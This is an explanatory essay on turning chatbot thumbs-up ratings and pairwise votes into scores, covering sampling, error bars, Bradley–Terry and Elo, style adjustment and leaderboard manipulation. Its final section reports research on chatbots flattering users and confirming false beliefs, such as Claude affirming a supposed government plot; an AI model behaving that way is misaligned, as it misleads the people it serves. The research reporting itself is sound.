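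Experience with chatbots is another difference to record, because thumbs probably say little about beginners who don't know they can give feedback.

Most of the available data is limited by language. PRISM's participants, for example, all spoke English. Zhang and colleagues collected a second dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. In this dataset, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but only 2,215 of the annotators belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

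Weights can restore a neglected group's influence, but they can't supply the ratings it never gave. Suppose half of a chatbot's users write in English but provide 9,500 of its 10,000 ratings. Giving the two halves equal weight removes the imbalance, but the result is then only about as precise as 1,900 ratings from a balanced sample, because half of it rests on 500 people. Collecting another 500 ratings from the smaller group would nearly double the precision in this sense, while another 500 from English speakers would add almost nothing. (How to combine the groups when they want different things is a separate question from how to sample them.)

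Even a representative sample of users can rate only the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same everyday requests and found that the English answers covered only 41% of participants' preferences. When they drew four ordinary answers from one model, at least one favoured traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Without such a step, users who would have preferred a religious answer to a question about grief might give a secular one a thumbs-up because it was kind, and the company would not learn that they preferred something else.

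## Combining individual ratings into scores

Suppose a team has corrected for selection bias as well as it can and has 1,000 ratings of a release, 790 of them thumbs-up. The score is 79%, but another 1,000 ratings of the same release would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard way to estimate this variation. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of a share *p* from *n* ratings is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.79 × 0.21/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 76.5% to 81.5%.

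### A thousand ratings from fifty people

Suppose that only 50 people gave those ratings, 20 each. Thirty of them are easy to please and gave 19 thumbs-up each, and the other 20 gave 11 each. The total is still 790. But if the sample had included 25 people of each kind, the score would have been 75%, which is outside the interval. Twenty ratings from one person are partly repeated measurements of how easily that person is pleased.

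To allow for this, the analyst groups the ratings by user. At the average rate, each user would have given 15.8 thumbs-up. Each lenient user gave 3.2 more than that, and each strict user gave 4.8 fewer. The analyst squares the differences for all fifty users, adds them up (768), takes the square root (27.7) and divides by the 1,000 ratings.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
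| Treating all 1,000 ratings as independent | 1.3 points | 76.5% to 81.5% |
| Grouping them by user | 2.8 points | 73.6% to 84.4% |

The team would get the wider interval from about 216 people who each rated one response. Collecting more ratings from the same fifty people would barely narrow it. If each of them rated 2,000 responses and kept the same habits, the first method would give an interval of ±0.25 points, while the grouped method would still give ±5.4.

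Miller applies the same correction to offline tests with several questions about the same passage. On one reading test, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

Accounting for differences between raters can change a study's conclusion. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared each pair of stories, and each reader cast 20 votes. The researchers resampled the pairs 10,000 times to see how much the result depended on the choice of stories. GPT-5's stories beat GPT-4o's overall in at least 99.9% of the resamples. When the researchers also allowed for differences between the readers, the lead was no longer statistically significant.

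Public voting sites have many more voters. By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, though a few people may have voted far more often. Grouping votes by voter also depends on recognising when two votes come from the same person. Chen and colleagues explain that the voter codes in Arena's log come from network addresses, so people who share an office address look like a single voter, and someone who votes from home and from work looks like two.

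### From votes to strengths

Votes between two answers need a different kind of score, because a model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B. The chance that B wins is *b*/(*a* + *b*), so the odds of A beating B are simply *a*/*b*. This means that odds multiply along a chain: (*a*/*b*) × (*b*/*c*) = *a*/*c*.

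Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and no one has compared A with C directly. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, in each pairing. The odds of A beating C should then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

Most leaderboards put strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The gap between two competitors is 400 × log₁₀ of the odds, so odds of ten to one give a gap of 400 points. Odds of 1.5 give a gap of about 70 points, which puts A about 140 points above C. Only the gaps matter, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change any predictions.

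With more than a few models, no set of strengths will match every result exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 60 of 100. The best fit then puts each model 47 points above the next, instead of 70, and predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 63% of the time. All three predictions are slightly off because one number per model can't represent C doing better against A than its record against B would suggest.

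These scores are also less certain than they look. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe a voting site for AI agents that operate a computer, and calculate how fast the uncertainty shrinks as votes accumulate. After *n* independent votes between two systems, the 95% interval for the gap in their scores extends at least 681/√*n* points either side of the estimate, which is 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000. The 70-point gap between A and B in the example could therefore be anything from about 1 to 140 points. A team would need more than 18,000 votes between two models to detect a true gap of five points.

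Kovuru and Jannu also group votes by judge. If the judges don't outnumber the systems being scored, their method gives no interval, because any interval would probably be too narrow.

### Scoring after every vote

Elo is also the name of a method for updating scores one vote at a time. After each vote, a model's score changes by *K* × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability implied by the current scores, and *K* sets how much a single vote can change a score. With *K* at 32, a model that beats another with the same score gains 16 points, and the loser drops 16.

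Bradley–Terry fits all the votes together, so their order makes no difference. In sequential Elo, recent votes count for more. Suppose A and B start level and A wins 60 of 100 votes, as before. If A wins its 60 first and then loses 40 in a row, Elo with *K* at 32 finishes with B roughly 400 points ahead. Bradley–Terry puts A 70 points ahead whatever the order. Real votes seldom arrive in such long runs, but the example shows why two analysts with the same log and different settings can publish different Elo rankings.

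Chiang and colleagues say that Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. Later evidence mostly supports this. When Tang and colleagues used ratings to predict the next vote in three Arena datasets, Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate than Bradley–Terry and two other methods. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings. In the same study, Bradley–Terry was reliable only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and it could otherwise overrate a new model. Glicko, a rating method used in chess and e-sports that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, gave the most consistent rankings.

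One advantage of sequential scores is that they can adapt when the thing being measured changes, because they never settle on a final value (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*). This helps if a company keeps altering a model under the same name, but the constant movement only adds noise when a release stays fixed.

A site can use both sequential Elo updates and periodic refitting. Kovuru and Jannu's design updates an Elo-style score immediately, so that voters see the effect of their vote, but refits the published leaderboard from the full log every 30 seconds. Refitting also lets the site remove a vote later found to be invalid. With sequential Elo, that vote has already affected every score that came after it.

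### Ties and "both are bad"

The basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that every vote has a winner. In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so the choice of how to code votes without a winner affects more than a third of the data.

A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. Kovuru and Jannu also count "both unacceptable" this way, since it expresses no preference between the two systems, but they keep it as a separate label too.

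| 100 votes between A and B | A's score with ties as half wins | Elo gap | Elo gap without the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for A, 40 for B | 60% | 70 | 70 |
| 40 for A, 20 for B, 40 ties | 60% | 70 | 120 |
| 40 for A, 20 for B, 40 "both are bad" | 60% | 70 | 120 |

All three rows give the same score, so the leaderboard doesn't show that users rejected both answers 40% of the time in the last row. Half wins also narrow the gaps between models' scores. If voters become pickier and press "both are bad" where they would once have chosen a winner, the gaps shrink even though the models stay the same.

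Dropping the ties avoids this pull, and it slightly improved Tang and colleagues' predictions. But it discards votes, and the remaining votes come disproportionately from requests where the answers clearly differed.

A third option is to give ties their own parameter, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) does. In a version that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed, the outcomes "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" have probabilities in the ratio *a* : *b* : *ν*√(*ab*), where *ν* measures how often people call ties in general. Ties are most likely between equally rated models, but the link is weak. If equals tie 36% of the time, models 200 points apart should still tie 32% of the time. Tang and colleagues found a drop of about that size, 4–11%, among the most unequal tenth of pairs, so their finding that ties had almost nothing to do with how close two models' ratings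 were doesn't count against this kind of model.

Whichever method a team chooses, it has to publish the share of "both are bad" votes separately.

### When groups want different things

So far the voters have differed only in how strict they are. They may also want opposite things. Suppose 55% of users rank three releases A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The first group might like short answers and the second long ones. If 100 users vote on every pair, the results are:

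| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 |

A wins a majority of its comparisons with each rival. But B has the most wins in total, with 145 to A's 110 and C's 45, and Bradley–Terry ranks B first, 92 points above A. The fitted scores predict that B would beat A 63% of the time, but B actually loses to A 55 to 45.

If all pairs of models meet equally often, a model with more wins must also have a higher fitted strength. This is because, at the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a stronger model has a better predicted chance against every opponent. Ranking by total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. In its familiar form, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, which produces the same totals of 110, 145 and 45.

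This result depends on every pair meeting equally often. If the site showed A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, the same users with the same opinions would put A first by about 18 points. Arena does show some pairs more than others, so Chiang and colleagues give a vote more weight the less likely the site was to choose that pair. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how the site chooses pairs. The ranking code the company published under its earlier name, LMArena, also reweights models with few votes. "Unbiased" here means that the scores match what equal pairing would have shown, and with these users equal pairing puts B first.

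B's lead also depends on including C. If the comparison includes only A and B, A wins. Adding C, which every user thinks is worse than B, puts B ahead of A even though no user has changed their mind about A and B. A company could therefore change which of its two candidates looks better by adding another model to the comparison.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons in the usual way also ranks answers by Borda count, if the pairs are drawn evenly and there is enough data. The count is taken across all "hidden contexts", their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is voting or what standard they have in mind.

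This isn't obviously a mistake. A is the last choice of 45% of users and B is the last choice of none, so a company that can release only one version might well prefer B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if the differences between people act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the ranking matches a ranking by average benefit to users. A single score also uses votes efficiently and can rank models that users have never compared directly.

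The main argument against it is that comparisons don't record how much anything matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A few users need that information badly. The votes go against mentioning the grants, although mentioning them would do more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. (They add that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous as well.)

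The Borda count also rewards insincere voting. In the example, if 36 of the 55 people who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall to 109 wins and A would come first with 110. Insincere voting is difficult on a blind voting site, since voters aren't supposed to know which answer is whose.

As an alternative, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that one set of raters would strongly dislike, cut this rate to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to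 66%. The improvement came entirely from using the low end. When they used the average of the range, the rate was 32%, worse than the ordinary model's.

More recent work connects this result to social choice, the theory of voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences is effectively a rule for making collective decisions, even if its designers didn't intend it to be. It notes that the usual method can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head, as A does here. It also cites a reservation from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless different answers and changes during training. This reservation matters less when a team is ranking only a few finished releases, which is much more like an election.

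An easy precaution for such a team is to publish the head-to-head results beside the scores. A reader who sees that A beat B 55 to 45 will know something is wrong with a ranking that puts B 92 points ahead.

### How few votes can change the leader

Even when everyone votes honestly and wants roughly the same thing, the top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores to check whether the leader changed.

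In a public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes (0.003% of the data) changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the two votes were losses by one of them to much weaker models. One user had asked how to make Python code that others could install, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it predicted that a typical user would have voted the other way both times.

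Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote affects the scores more when its result is more surprising. A loss with a predicted probability of 10% changes a model's score almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model. Even so, removing one such loss from a model with 5,000 votes would raise its score by only about 0.15 Elo points. Two votes can change the order of two models only if their scores are a fraction of a point apart.

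Huang and colleagues confirmed that the small gap was responsible. When they took the second-placed model out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they took out the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63. An NBA ranking had the same weakness, and removing 17 of its 109,892 games changed the top team.

The most stable ranking tested came from MT-bench, where changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. The paper suggests that MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions made its ranking more stable. That may be right, but the dataset covers only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead.

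These are worst cases, because the method looks for the most damaging votes. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes instead, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. So the result shows that the data gave almost no reason to place one GPT-4 preview above the other, not that Arena's ranking as a whole was unreliable.

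A confidence interval would have given the same warning. Arena now uses these intervals to publish a "rank spread" beside each model's position, showing the best and worst ranks the model could have. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. If two models' spreads overlap, Arena treats them as tied.

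This rule is cautious, as an invented example from Kovuru and Jannu shows. The leader's interval runs from 1,073 to 1,206 and the runner-up's from 988 to 1,111. The intervals overlap, yet when Kovuru and Jannu drew new scores at random from within the uncertainty, the leader came first 97% of the time. To compare two particular models, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

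Ranks based on intervals can also change abruptly. Huang and colleagues found that removing 29 votes from the Arena data could change which models shared first place, because models count as tied only while their intervals overlap. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, which by Kovuru and Jannu's formula still leaves at least 22 points of uncertainty on either side. A new release that enters five points above the old one may be better, but there are too few votes at that stage to tell.

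## Correcting for length, formatting, answer order and manipulated votes

More votes narrow the interval around a score, but they don't correct the score if something other than quality consistently sways votes in one direction. Length is the most obvious possible cause. The data company Scale AI runs a voting site called SEAL Showdown and measures answer length in tokens, pieces of text that are usually a little shorter than a word. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

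Longer answers may also be better, since a more knowledgeable model can include more information. Voting sites therefore try to estimate how much of each model's score is associated with the length and formatting of its answers.

### Adding style to the ranking model

Style adjustment keeps the Bradley–Terry strengths, *a* and *b*, and adds terms for the visible differences between the two answers:

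log(odds that A wins) = log *a* − log *b* + *γ*₁*d*₁ + *γ*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each *γ* measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. Software estimates the strengths and the *γ*s together from the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which predict the winner if both answers had the same length and formatting.

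*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced this adjustment to Arena with four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. The adjustment divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a gap of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

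Here is a small invented example with length as the only feature, recorded simply as which answer was longer:

| Which answer was longer | Votes | A's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| B's | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts A 42 points ahead. But the longer answer wins 60% of the time whether A or B wrote it, so the adjusted model gives A and B equal strength and attributes the whole lead to length.

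When Li and colleagues adjusted Arena's rankings for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the strongest link with votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later adjusted for emoji and the answer's emotional tone as well in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

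### Bias or part of a good answer

Two explanations fit the votes in the example. Voters may prefer longer responses just because they are longer. Or each model's responses may be longer when they are more complete, and A's may be more complete more often. In that case, the adjustment removes credit that A deserves.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes out its reasoning step by step produces a longer answer and often a better one, and that the votes don't reveal whether the voter rewarded length or quality. Arena gives a similar warning about tone, because cheerful answers may also tend to be good ones.

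The most detailed evidence comes from the French site compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* analyses 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and compares 116 models. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, controlling for which models wrote the two answers.

| Feature | On its own | With all five formatting features | With length and language as well |
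|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (could be chance) | 2.4% |
| Length | | | 8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | 16.8% |

These are modest effects on any one vote. Odds 19% higher turn an even contest into 54% against 46%. They also overlap heavily, because long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists. An analyst who looked only at lists would have credited them with 17%, and nearly all of that disappears once the other features are in the model. (The last column rests on about 10,000 fewer votes, but this makes little difference. On exactly the same votes, the figure for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0%.)

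Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in each 50-word stretch. It is almost unrelated to length, so it doesn't share the problem. But it may partly reflect the use of technical terms, and answers that use the right ones are often better.

Some of the results seem to reflect quality more than bias. Extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, as expected if voters wanted complete answers without padding. Code blocks went with 13% higher odds on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. The researchers sorted the requests using simple keyword rules they hadn't validated, so the code-block result is only suggestive.

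Bold text looks more suspicious than vocabulary. Its link with winning was 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange and 3.1% when they had continued the conversation, while the figure for vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold type might attract attention at first and matter less once people have read more. But the drop could also arise because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or more patience.

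Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, switching on the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Many people would find the adjusted order more believable only because they already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model, so the researchers compared the rankings with tests that involve no human votes. The broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers 38 of the models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the ranking adjusted for everything. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven tests, although each difference could be due to chance.

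If formatting were pure decoration, removing it should have brought the ranking closer to those tests, but it didn't. This is weak evidence that capable models also format well. It is weak partly because the index doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, the two models that moved so far in the ranking.

Only an experiment that shows people the same content in different forms can separate the two explanations. Wu and Aji came close to this in *Style Over Substance*, where people and language models judged answers with deliberately planted flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. That ranking is hard to defend as a judgement of quality, so at least some of the preference for polish is a bias.

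A direct test would show one answer with and without bold text to randomly chosen voters. That would show only whether bold text wins votes. A nurse who finds the right dose faster because it is in bold has a good reason to prefer that version, so the experiment should also measure whether readers find and understand what they need. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is sensible until someone has run such an experiment. If a new release leads only in the raw ranking, its gain came with longer or more heavily formatted answers, and someone should read a sample of them.

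The adjustment also has to suit the product. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected its search leaderboard differently from ordinary chat, and went back to unadjusted search scores while it studied the difference.

### Answer order and speed

Suppose two identical models compete, and voters favor the answer on the left by 1.2 to 1. If one model always appears on the left, it wins 54.5% of the votes and finishes 32 rating points ahead of the other. If the site randomly chooses which model appears on the left for each pair of answers, each model wins half the votes on average.

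Random order stops position from favouring one model, but votes based on position still shrink the measured gap between models. If a fifth of voters always click on the left, a model that would otherwise get 60% of the votes will get 58%, and its lead will shrink from 70 Elo points to 56.

The size of the answer-order effect seems to depend on the setting. On compar:IA, the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the votes, which shows no sign of an effect. Arena found one in 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its ranking model, as it does for length, but it didn't publish their sizes.

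There is much less evidence about speed. Scale AI's site shows both answers as the models write them, so voters can see which is slower. Slower answers did better, even after controlling for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests people take the wait as a sign of more careful thought. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering dropped from second place to seventh.

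That drop may be too large. Claude models that reasoned first also beat their ordinary versions on the hardest requests, so users sometimes got a better answer for waiting. People who have agreed to compare two answers also expect to wait for both, whereas someone who wants a quick recipe may get annoyed by the delay. A company could learn more by delaying some of one model's answers at random and checking whether the ratings change.

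### Deliberate manipulation

So far we have assumed that everyone votes in good faith, but someone who wants a particular model to do well could vote for it whatever it writes. Hiding the models' names is only a weak defence, because software can often recognise a model from its text.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added fake votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones. Voting only for the favoured model was inefficient, because the site had more than 190 models and each appeared in about 1% of comparisons. But in a Bradley–Terry ranking every score depends on all the others, so a vote between two other models can also help the favoured one. When the simulated manipulator voted in those comparisons too, hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the total, models rose by about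 ten places, compared with four when the manipulator voted only for the favoured model.

The larger gains depend on the manipulator always knowing which models wrote the answers. In a test where half of the comparisons stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a smaller Arena dataset of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes was enough to move many models up two or three places, and 10,000 votes moved some up by as many as 20 places. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Its smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate.

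A small change in score can cause a large change in rank. The models whose ranks were easiest to change scored just below a cluster of others, so a few extra points moved them past several models at once.

Fleisig and colleagues also show that a ranking can be manipulated even when every vote is honest. Asking many questions in a language that one model handles unusually well can raise that model by up to 15 places. Entering copies of an unrelated model can have as large an effect, for the same reason that adding release C changed the order of A and B in the earlier example. Together, the two methods moved one model up 45 places.

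Both teams worked on stored votes and left the live leaderboards alone, so their results show what is possible and not that anyone has done it. They also tested several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Effect in simulation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts that keep casting the same vote | Removed 80% of the gain from the simplest method | A manipulator can vary the votes |
| Flagging accounts with unusual voting patterns | Detected some methods well | Missed most manipulators who also cast some normal votes |
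| Discarding votes that contradict a confident prediction | Cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven | Discards honest upsets too |
| Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8 | The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81 |

Discarding surprising votes is the most worrying of these methods if the goal is an accurate score. Some users honestly prefer the weaker model's answer, and their votes keep the stronger model's score from climbing too high. A site that removes those votes will exaggerate the gaps between models.

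Requiring accounts seems more promising, because a manipulator would then need many real people. Scale AI verifies its users and allows each one account, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons supply 95% of its data. But some visitors won't sign up, which brings back the problem of who votes. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language can't dominate.

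Arena mostly cleans its data after collecting it. In July 2025 it tightened two of its filters. The filter for heavily repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes, and the filter for conversations in which users try to find out a model's identity removes less than 4%. In September it began dropping votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

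A company can also gain from perfectly honest votes by choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several sources covering about two million Arena comparisons. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten in early 2025. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

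The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a company tests ten variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. With about 1,200 votes each, the standard error of each score is about 10 points. Every variant has an even chance of scoring above 1,200, so the chance that none of them does is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The average result for the best of *N* equal variants is:

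expected best score = true score + *c* × standard error

Here *c* depends only on *N*. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If the company tests ten variants and publishes the best, it will report 1,215 on average, or 1,220 if it tests 27. An equally good rival that enters only one model will score 1,200 on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's small model Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected in its response to the paper that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that noise.

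They disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation helps little because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable if the variants differ only by luck.

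Real variants also differ in other ways. Two versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, in which case choosing the higher-scoring version would bring a lasting gain. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is fair as long as the model Arena's visitors like best is also best for everyone else.

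The version of a model that users vote on can differ greatly from the one released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place, and that users then noticed the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

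Arena also says that the part due to luck fades as new votes arrive. How quickly it fades depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. If the site pools old and new votes, a variant that is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about seven points too high after another 3,000. If it counts only the new votes, the error is zero on average from the start.

Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not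 the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the other downloadable ones brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the value of Arena data by training a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps a model with questions like Arena's, but not how much it would raise the model's live score.

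Arena has since adopted some of the paper's proposals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules:

- Companies may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant.
- If a company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, did this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel.
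- A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before the official release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical.
- Arena keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 that it had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 on the official list.
- Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing. In April 2026 Arena's rules still mentioned showing new and leading models more often, and the current version allows only unspecified adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

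The rules still set no fixed limit on private variants and don't require every score to be published. Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena has a commercial reason to be cautious about adding such rules, since it earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*. Readers can see from the "preliminary" label that a score may fall, but to estimate by how much, they would need to know how many variants the company tried, which the label doesn't show.

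## Testing whether users' approval matches their interests

Even honest ratings, perfectly counted, can be weak evidence of whether a chatbot's advice was good. Suppose the chatbot calls a job applicant's cover letter excellent and the applicant presses thumbs-up. The rating accurately records what the applicant thought, but the employer hasn't read the letter yet. The applicant asked for an opinion because they couldn't judge the letter themselves, and most people enjoy praise.

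*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, shows how ratings can reflect users' experience but not how much they benefit. Participants wrote with AI prompts that they could like or dislike. Among the 110 who rated at least one prompt, those who liked more of them also reported a better user experience (correlation 0.33), but likes had no significant link with changes in well-being. A sample of this size could easily miss a correlation of 0.2, so likes may still contain a little information about well-being.

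### Approval of conversations that could mislead

*Who's in Charge?* tests the same question on real use. The researchers, led from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the user comes to believe something false. In a severe case, Claude confirms that a government plot against the user is real.
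- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values, such as a break-up message that they send word for word.

A transcript rarely shows what a user valued before the conversation or did after it, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each distortion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no real relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

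Over 95% of these ratings were within one level of the human label. This test is lenient, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation that people hadn't labelled severe. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of trouble. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise count. Because the behaviour is so rare, correcting for false alarms could change the rates a lot.

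Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

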